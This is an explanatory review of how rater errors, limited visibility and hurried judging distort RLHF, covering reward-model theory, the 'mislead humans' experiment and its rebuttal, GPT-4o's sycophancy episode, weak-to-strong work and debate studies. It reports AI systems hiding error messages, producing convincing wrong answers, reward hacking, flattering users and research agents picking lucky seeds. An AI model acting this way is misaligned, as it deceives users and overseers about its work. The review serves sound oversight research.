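Random reading errors shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B 99 percent of the time, the true gap is 4.6 in log-odds, but if errors flip 25 percent of the labels, the fitted gap is only 1.07. A reward model fitted to such labels would still penalise a disastrous answer more than a mediocre one, but by much less than it should.

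Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose a correction for flipped labels. During training, a loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits each label. If 25 percent of labels are flipped, their method multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 1.5 and subtracts half the loss on the opposite label. On average, the result equals the loss on clean labels. They tested this by training a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40 percent of the labels. The reviews scored 0.78 on average with an ordinary reward model, 0.94 with the correction and 0.99 with clean labels. The researchers set the flip rate themselves, but a developer with real ratings would have to estimate it.

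Random labeling errors do more harm when the two outputs are hard to tell apart. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) treat the examples a model learns from as two clusters of points in its internal representation, one for each correct label. They prove that if the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough examples, the model's error rate stays near zero until close to 50 percent of the labels are flipped. If the clusters overlap, the model needs far more examples. When Im and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of statements with deliberately flipped labels, accuracy fell sooner, as more labels were flipped, on the set whose clusters were closer together.

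The model may well represent two summaries almost identically if they differ only in how they report a confidence interval. If so, random labeling errors would do the most damage on the comparisons that raters also find hardest. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, so the flip rate in the example above is realistic. Those estimates don't show whether the noise is random or how much of it comes from misreading.

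### Mistakes that raters share

Raters probably misread some pairs more often than others. In the drug trial example, summary B is smoother than A but makes a false claim. Suppose 60 percent of raters miss the false claim and choose B nine times in ten for its prose, while the other 40 percent notice it and always choose A. Then A gets 46 percent of the votes, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer more certain that B is better. If raters who miss the claim still choose B nine times in ten, B wins whenever more than about 56 percent of raters miss it.

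Developers sometimes collect several ratings of each pair and keep the majority view. If five raters are each right 65 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 76 percent of the time. But if each is right only 35 percent of the time, because the wrong answer reads better, the majority is right 24 percent of the time. With 25 raters, the majority is right 94 percent of the time in the first case and 6 percent in the second. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this result for juries in 1785.

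The calculation requires raters' mistakes to be independent. Casper and colleagues warn that these mistakes can be correlated, and reading the same text is an obvious reason. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in courtrooms because all the jurors' votes depend on one body of evidence. Misleading evidence pushes every vote in the same direction, and a confusing statistic can do the same to raters' judgments.

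Suppose three quarters of pairs are straightforward, and each rater gets 80 percent of them right. The other quarter are misleading, and each rater gets only 20 percent of those right. Average accuracy is still 65 percent, but adding raters now helps much less.

| Raters per pair | Majority correct if mistakes are independent | Majority correct if a quarter of pairs mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
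| 5 | 76% | 72% |
| 25 | 94% | 75% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 75% |

Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem, because any two raters would agree on 68 percent of the straightforward pairs and 68 percent of the misleading ones.

The effect may be visible in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, where taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If the raters had differed from the researchers independently, agreement would have risen to about 81 percent. The raters' shared mistakes could explain the shortfall, but so could their shared tastes or the researchers' own mistakes.

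It may be hard to make raters more accurate without also making their mistakes more alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. For example, shared instructions could make every rater more accurate but also lead all of them to overlook anything the instructions leave out.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

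Lang and colleagues analyse what training does when raters have an access limit. Let s be everything that happened while an AI system did a task, o the part the rater saw, and G(s) the true value of the result by the rater's own standards. The rater doesn't know s, so they consider each sequence of events s′ that might have produced o and give it a probability B(s′ | o). The value they see in the result is the average

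G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

The rater then compares results by their apparent values, following the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values, unlimited comparisons, and a developer who fits the reward model as though the rater had seen everything. They also assume that the rater could judge any result correctly if they knew what had happened. These assumptions are generous, so any failure comes from the rater's limited access to what happened.

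Under these assumptions, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G. As Casper and colleagues observe, no function of what the rater sees can capture the true value if that value depends on something hidden from the rater. Training therefore favours whatever looks best to the rater.

The theorem gives two ways training can go wrong when the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The trained behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so its average G_obs − G is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate its results more, underestimate them less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the second failure overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to make a good impression. The system need not intend either one.

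Their software example can produce both. An assistant has installed one program, worth 1 point, and can stop there or try to install another. Success brings the total to 11 points, and a visible failure brings it to −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure brings the total to −5, lower than a visible one because the user would rather know. If the log has no entries after the first installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure.

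A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent values the silent log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. A suspicious rater who puts it at 90 percent values the same log at −4.4. The table gives the average value of each choice with a trusting rater and a 50 percent chance that the second installation succeeds, and with a suspicious rater and a 10 percent chance.

| Assistant's choice | True value (50% chance) | Value to trusting rater | True value (10% chance) | Value to suspicious rater |
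|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hiding errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, training teaches the assistant to hide errors, although showing them is better. Hiding them looks best to the rater until the rater thinks there is more than a five in six chance that a silent log conceals a failure. With the suspicious rater, the assistant should stop, but training teaches it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error shows the rater that it hid nothing. Similarly, an assistant could add pages of unwanted working to a written answer to reassure a doubtful rater.

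Lang and colleagues then ask whether a developer who knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them. In four simulated cases, ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour. A reward model that took the rater's beliefs into account led to the right behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed errors, so the developer could not infer from the ratings how much the rater valued each kind of success, even with more ratings of the same logs.

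### Modelling what the rater believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the analysis to comprehension failures, such as when someone reads a complete mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct. Like a rater who can't see everything, this person can form false beliefs about the output, and their ratings reflect those beliefs.

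The earlier model needed a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody works out. Lang and Forré instead describe an output by a list of features, such as clear prose or a false claim. The true value of an output is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes it. The rater judges the output using the same weights, but applies them to the features the rater believes are present.

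Suppose each unit of clarity adds 1 point to a summary's value to the rater and a false claim subtracts 3. Summary A has one unit of clarity and no false claim, so it is worth 1. Summary B has two units of clarity and a false claim, so it is worth −1, but a rater who misses the claim values it at 2 and chooses it. An ordinary reward model trained on this choice would score summaries like B higher. A developer who knew that the rater had missed the claim could instead treat the choice as a preference for a clear summary without false claims, and the rating would still be useful.

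This works only if the ratings contain enough information about each feature. If no rater ever notices a false claim, the developer can't learn from their choices that a false claim lowers an output's true value by 3 points. Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover the true values when the raters' beliefs, across all the outputs they judge, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. So raters don't need to catch every false claim, but they must catch some, and the developer must know which ones they catch.

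That knowledge is hard to get, and a developer who could tell exactly what each rater had misread would hardly need the rater to check the text. Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible account of the rater's beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent every set of values and judgments that the exact one allows, and if the ratings still determine the true values. They suggest building the flexible account from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

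### Outputs too long to judge

Yan and Lipton, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider raters who can judge an output reliably only if it is below a certain length. Nobody could train a model to write longer texts by having these raters judge them whole. Yan and Lipton's solution is to divide the work, so that for an essay, one part of the system chooses the arguments and another writes them out. With 20 arguments of 200 words each, a rater would never have to judge more than 200 words at once, even though the essay is 4,000 words long.

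They prove that this can work when raters give each part a numerical score. As training continues, the system approaches the best performance possible with the chosen division, and the shortfalls in the parts add up instead of multiplying. The scores must include a large bonus for completing the assigned part. Without it, the system could score well with an elegant passage that never makes the intended argument, which the next passage needs.

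The result is weaker for comparisons. Yan and Lipton show that raters may have to compare larger plans as well as short passages. This is partly because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so comparing two versions of the same argument shows which is better written but not whether another argument would have served the essay better. Raters comparing plans also have to allow for how well the system can currently write each part.

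The proof assumes that someone already knows a good way to divide the task and that the system can complete every part. This is plausible for an essay with an outline, but less so for a technical report in which a caveat on page 2 changes the meaning of a table on page 9. Someone who rates only page 9 has an access limit because they can't see the caveat, even if they read that page perfectly. The proof also limits the length of the output but does not address the length of its source. Raters may have to read 4,000 words to check a 200-word summary.

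### Whether the reward model learns the truth or the raters' view of it

None of these results shows how often raters misread or how often they make the same mistake. Those rates have to be measured, and most existing measurements involve short outputs, such as those in which Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors.

Even with those numbers, we would not know what a reward model learns from raters' mistakes. In the example where a quarter of pairs mislead raters, a reward model that always scored the truly better output higher would correctly predict 65 percent of individual labels, while one that always favored the output most raters prefer would predict 80 percent. Training rewards accurate prediction of the labels, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the model would learn to favor the output most raters prefer. Lang and colleagues' theorem describes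 this situation.

Real training uses limited data, so the outcome depends partly on which pattern is easier to learn. If the misleading outputs share an obvious feature, such as a confident tone, a reward model could pick it up from relatively few examples. If they have little in common except that people misunderstand them, it might treat the wrong labels as noise and learn to favour accurate outputs. It may also be easier for a language model with a good deal of medical knowledge to recognise an accurate summary than to predict which statistics a layperson will misread. Some models outperform the weaker supervisors who labelled their training data, but the mathematics doesn't establish whether they would also overcome mistakes that most human readers share.

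## Training experiments: do misreadings reach the trained model?

Researchers can find out what a model learns from flawed approval by training it on that approval and comparing its answers with gold labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with a reading task and a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In 2026 other researchers found serious flaws in how the team had trained the models, and those flaws change what we can learn about reading from the experiment.

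### How wrong answers became more convincing

For the reading task, the team took questions from QuALITY and kept two options for each, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. A small Llama 2 model had to choose an option and argue for it. The team trained it separately against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts from an earlier debate experiment, where they judged arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one was trained on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

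Thirty-five raters then judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes per answer and could see the question, the model's argument and the whole passage. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The team had hired 45 people and dropped 10 after a practice round, mainly for low accuracy and for agreeing with whatever the model argued. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

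For the programming task, a second model wrote solutions to puzzles from the APPS collection. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests. A correct program had to pass all the official tests, 34 on average. The reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

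| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points. The team calculated false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in those rates doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance after training.

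Raters tried just as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on both versions' reading answers, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). Error rates rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent of the programmers, so the increase was not caused by a few gullible people. The statistical evidence for the programmers' increase is marginal (p = 0.049) because there were only ten of them.

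The raters' written reasons suggest why they believed the trained model. The original model sometimes invented nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

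The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out.

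As a check, the team also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seem to have made the wrong answers more convincing.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward. Each trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. They found that this happened because neither the reward model nor the model in training was given enough of the passage to do its task.

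The reward model received the question, the options and the argument without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, because the code cut passages to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and rated the cut version insufficient for 86 to 88 percent of questions.

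A model that guessed on those questions and got every other one right would score about 57 percent, and the reading model started at about 52. Unless the wording of the options gave hints, it had almost no room to improve, so it isn't surprising that RLHF failed to make it more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering, and wrote a new prompt for the reward model that explained which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, although their plot of the training run shows a rise from 36 to 70 percent. Reward and accuracy rose together, whereas in the original set-up the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly. That earlier result is an example of reward hacking, in which a model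 raises its reward without getting better at the task.

To see how much the passages mattered, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but removed the story from the reward model's input and cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to 50 percent, which confirms that the model needed the text to learn. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared even without the text. This doesn't fit their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts may have prevented it, but they did not test those changes separately. The original fall in accuracy was also only about two points, which could be chance.

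We can't tell from this test whether the model had stopped learning to persuade. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy, so a model whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays near 50 percent could still be getting more convincing. Checking this would require a new study with human raters, which Chandna and colleagues did not run. They also retrained a model in only one of the three settings, partly because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days.

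The task-specific reward model had the same limitation, so its results are open to the same objection. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off the end of 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions. Most descriptions were complete, so the programming result is less doubtful than the reading results. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged dense code. That would help explain why people found the trained model's programs hard to read.

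The original team replied that it had limited the information by design. People with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so in the team's view a reward model without the passage imitates a hurried rater. The team also argued that cutting long texts is common, since many companies can't afford to train on them in full.

The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair. An average reader gets through only about 18 percent of a QuALITY passage in three minutes, but can search the rest for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The comparison also doesn't justify shortening the passage for the answering model, because a rater's haste doesn't stop that model from reading the whole document. The people who provided the task-specific labels had no time limit, but they could not see the whole passage, a common arrangement in debate studies.

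Readers of the original paper were unlikely to notice any of this. The paper presents the training as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts, although a list of the reward model's inputs in an appendix omits the passage.

### Access, haste or comprehension?

The raters' error rate before RLHF doesn't depend on the disputed training. Carefully chosen raters who could read the whole passage misjudged 41 to 43 percent of the answers, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. If we assume that they either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it only 14 to 18 percent of the time.

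Lack of time is the most likely main cause, since QuALITY's readers got more than 90 percent right when they could read the whole passage. The model's arguments may also have misled people even before RLHF began. Pang and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 23 points above guessing with 45 seconds, four options and no argument to read. Wen and colleagues' raters scored only 7 to 9 points above guessing, although they had three minutes and two options. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people and Wen and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong option for each question.

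The increase in false positives also still holds for the models that the team trained, since people did accept more of their wrong answers. But we can no longer assume that ordinary RLHF has this effect on reading tasks. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion: if the reward model can't check an argument against its source, and the model in training can't find the right answer, training can produce wrong answers that convince people in a hurry.

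In the reading task, no rater's misreading of a passage reached the trained model, because the 35 raters only tested the finished models. The flaw in training was that the people who gave the task-specific labels lacked the full passage. The Arena votes were about other questions. The raters who were later fooled were mostly short of time. Comprehension failures may explain a few of their verdicts, such as when they accepted an argument that contained a subtle fallacy about causes, but the team describes such cases only as examples and doesn't count them.

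The programming task is closer to what happens when raters share a bad habit. The reward was based on a shortcut that people take, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests without being correct. Its code was also harder to understand, so training may have caused some comprehension failures. However, the team built this reward by hand, and a reward model trained on raters' real verdicts might have learned something else.

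A cleaner test would be to train one model on labels from people who had three minutes per passage and another on labels from people who had half an hour. Both models, and their reward models, would see the full text. If the first model made more of the mistakes that hurried readers make, those mistakes must have passed through the ratings. A similar test of comprehension could use technical documents, with one model trained on labels from specialists and the other on labels from laypeople, all of whom had plenty of time.

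### A released model that flattered its users

Flawed approval has affected at least one widely used product. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

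This feedback came from users, whereas most of the evidence on rating quality concerns paid raters. More careful reading would probably not have changed many of the users' clicks, as with the Arena voters who preferred agreement. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between users and paid raters. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products through user feedback, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is with paid raters.

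The GPT-4o case also shows how approval can mislead a developer deciding whether to release a model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

### Models that outperform their supervisors

Flawed labels don't always produce an equally flawed model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human rater. They trained the small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on gold labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

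PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student trained on its labels 75 percent, and the copy trained on gold labels 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that did no better than its supervisor would score 0.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 provided the labels for training GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. That rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to favour confident predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. If so, a model that already understands confidence intervals could still interpret them correctly after training on labels from raters who misread them.

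The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They also warned that their set-up may be too optimistic, because human mistakes may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's mistakes are for today's models. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which presumably includes many examples of people misreading statistics.

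Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why the kind of mistake matters. They split a supervisor's squared error into a part that the student is able to reproduce, E_in, and a part that it is not, E_out. For a simple linear student,

supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = A + E_in

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out E_out, so it beats its supervisor whenever E_out is larger than A. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

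Large language models are not linear, but the result suggests that a developer can't predict from raters' accuracy alone how much harm the raters' mistakes will do. Mistakes with a pattern that the model can learn, such as trusting confident prose, do more damage than mistakes with no pattern. Li and Cai also prove that a developer can't always tell from unlabelled data whether the student will improve on its supervisors, because two situations can look identical in that data but require opposite decisions. Telling them apart takes some correct labels.

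*Trust Functions* (2026) also uses a few correct labels. The researchers used them to train a filter that predicts which of a weak model's labels are reliable, then trained strong models only on the labels that passed. On general knowledge, maths and chess, these models did about as well as those trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. A similar filter for human ratings would have to predict which texts people misread, and training it would require careful expert readings.

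In another follow-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The task was to use a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

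The agents could submit unlimited attempts to reach that score, and the team caught them exploiting this by picking lucky random seeds. The method behind the best score still carried over to separate maths and coding datasets. But when the team tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team suspects that its way of questioning the model failed to draw out the model's knowledge, and that a better way might work.

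The training data and part of the test data also came from HelpSteer2 and a successor, both labeled with human ratings. Closing the gap on this data means predicting those ratings as well as a model trained on them directly, so any misreading the raters shared would count as correct. This follow-up therefore shows that a model can recover from a weaker model's mistakes, but doesn't test whether it can recover from mistakes most people make.

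### Correcting a weak reward with a little expert feedback

A developer can train mostly on cheap ratings and pay for careful expert judgment of a small sample, rather than rely on the model to overcome its supervisors' mistakes. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using a design called sandwiching, in which a weak supervisor trains the model and a more capable one checks the results. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for AI alignment experiments. A copy of each model graded its output, and a stronger Claude Opus model played the expert.

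When the small graders worked alone, the expert's scores rose at first but soon fell, while the graders' scores kept rising. Even when Ye and Benton stopped training at the best point, the models had gained only 8 percent for stories and 39 percent for plans of what they could gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

The researchers then had the expert write detailed feedback on a sample of outputs and trained the grader to reproduce the expert's judgments. They repeated this with fresh outputs as training went on, since a grader that works on a model's early writing may fail on its later writing. For the plans, this recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert judgments. For the stories, it recovered about 80 percent of the gain with as few as a twentieth of the judgments, and all of it with a third. Putting the expert's guidance in the grader's prompt without retraining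 recovered at most about 35 percent in either setting.

Written feedback mattered more than scores. In the story setting, a grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 training steps after every update. A grader that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that learned from both. A score doesn't show whether the expert disliked the plot or the prose, much as a preference label doesn't show whether a rater noticed a false claim.

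Even the reduced expert workload is substantial. The version for stories that used the fewest expert judgments began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. At 260 words a minute, a person would need about 190 hours to read the first 3,000 stories once. Technical reports would take longer, and the expert would also have to read the sources.

Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Their expert was an AI model whose judgment they treated as correct. Human experts may disagree with one another or misread a technical plan. A mistake that the expert makes consistently would affect every later output, as would a mistake in a scoring guide.

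## Debate experiments: can arguments stand in for reading the text?

Even with the savings that Ye and Benton found, an expert has to read a great deal of text. Debate, in which two people or models argue for opposite answers, is meant to reduce that reading. If each debater exposes the other's errors, the judge only has to understand the points in dispute and doesn't need to read the whole text.

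### How a debate could replace reading

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate.

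"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather in Alaska. If both debaters always choose their strongest point, the outcome of this one line of argument is evidence of how the others would have ended.

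A debate can also shrink a task that the judge could never do alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

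Irving and colleagues put this in terms of a judge H who can only do quick calculations. If Alice makes statement x about question q and Bob gives reply y, Alice can be sure of winning when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that she has a statement no reply can defeat. They show that with enough rounds and perfect debaters, such a judge could settle any problem in PSPACE. This class includes problems, such as perfect play in a Go game with a turn limit, that seem far too hard for the judge to check directly. They call the result an analogy, because people are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

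The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". When a text is too long for the judge, the debaters reveal small parts of it, which works only if they can't fake those parts. In an early test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when debaters chose the pixels.

In principle, debaters could help with every cause of a bad rating. They could show a judge an unseen passage, save a hurried judge time, or explain a statistic the judge did not understand. Experiments with human judges have mostly tested whether debaters can find the right passage.

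### One question with two arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used passages and questions from QuALITY in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They kept two options for each question, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one or the other. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the passage. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

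One question asked what showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct option was that he did not realise people in the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar, would consider him a celebrity. The wrong option was his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

The writer defending the correct option argued that Si had dreamed of such places while alone in his spacecraft and seemed taken aback when a woman recognised him. That writer's snippets included his flustered reply when she noticed his space pin. The other writer argued that Si cared little for prestige, and quoted a line in which he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" to the watch.

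Both writers quoted the story accurately, and both made Si sound modest. The snippets supply the evidence, but to choose correctly, a judge still has to work out that wanting a more useful reward is not the same as being humble.

### When judges could search the passage

The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full passage for each question. Sometimes they saw only the passage, sometimes they also saw both writers' snippets, and sometimes they saw the passage with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the passage. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The table breaks down their accuracy by how the researchers had picked the wrong option.

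| Why the wrong option was tempting | Passage only | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers had often chosen it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers had called it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

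Many judges probably didn't read the arguments closely. The median judge took 54 seconds when shown snippets and 57 seconds when shown snippets and arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length contain about 170 words, which would take an average adult more than 40 seconds to read, so judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the passage. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, and ignoring them made no significant difference to accuracy. More time might not have helped, since longer time limits hardly changed the results in a pilot.

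Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments. Ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although correct and incorrect arguments were equally long on average.

The writers in this experiment never answered each other, so nobody pointed out the weakness in the argument about the watch. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals, each with its own snippets, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They chose sixteen judges for their accuracy in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, enough to read about a quarter of a passage. Judges could abstain if unsure.

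| What judges saw with the passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Snippets from both rounds | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. When the team changed the payments so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure, wrong answers fell to 13–14 percent with or without arguments. But judges abstained on 20–26 percent of questions.

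Poor writing is unlikely to explain the result. Two people graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals. The average grade was above 7 out of 10, and those for the correct answer scored higher.

A better explanation is that judges who can search the passage need debaters less. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship, and the wrong option was that it was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. One writer argued that the ship's masters were probably bounty hunters, while another objected that the story never mentions any. A judge who can search the story for "bounty hunters" can settle that dispute in seconds.

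### When judges saw only quotes

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters read the whole story and could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The software highlighted real quotes, so judges knew they were verbatim. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

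The team ranked judges on a leaderboard by the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they had asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and put both answers at 50 percent would score −1. One who asked for two more rounds and then gave the correct answer 90 percent would score −0.25, but giving it only 10 percent would score −3.42. Judges therefore did best by reporting their honest confidence and stopping when another round was unlikely to help.

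The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn, so judges received the same amount of text per round as in debate. The team also ran both set-ups with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

| Set-up | Sessions | Judges correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
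| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates came fairly close to 92.5 percent accuracy, which the team estimated was the highest possible because some questions were flawed. They saw only 3.5 percent of the story, in quotes. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read, while the average story would take nearly 20.

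The difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team also began the debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancies until June, and the participants changed over those months. The team's extra checks partly control for this.

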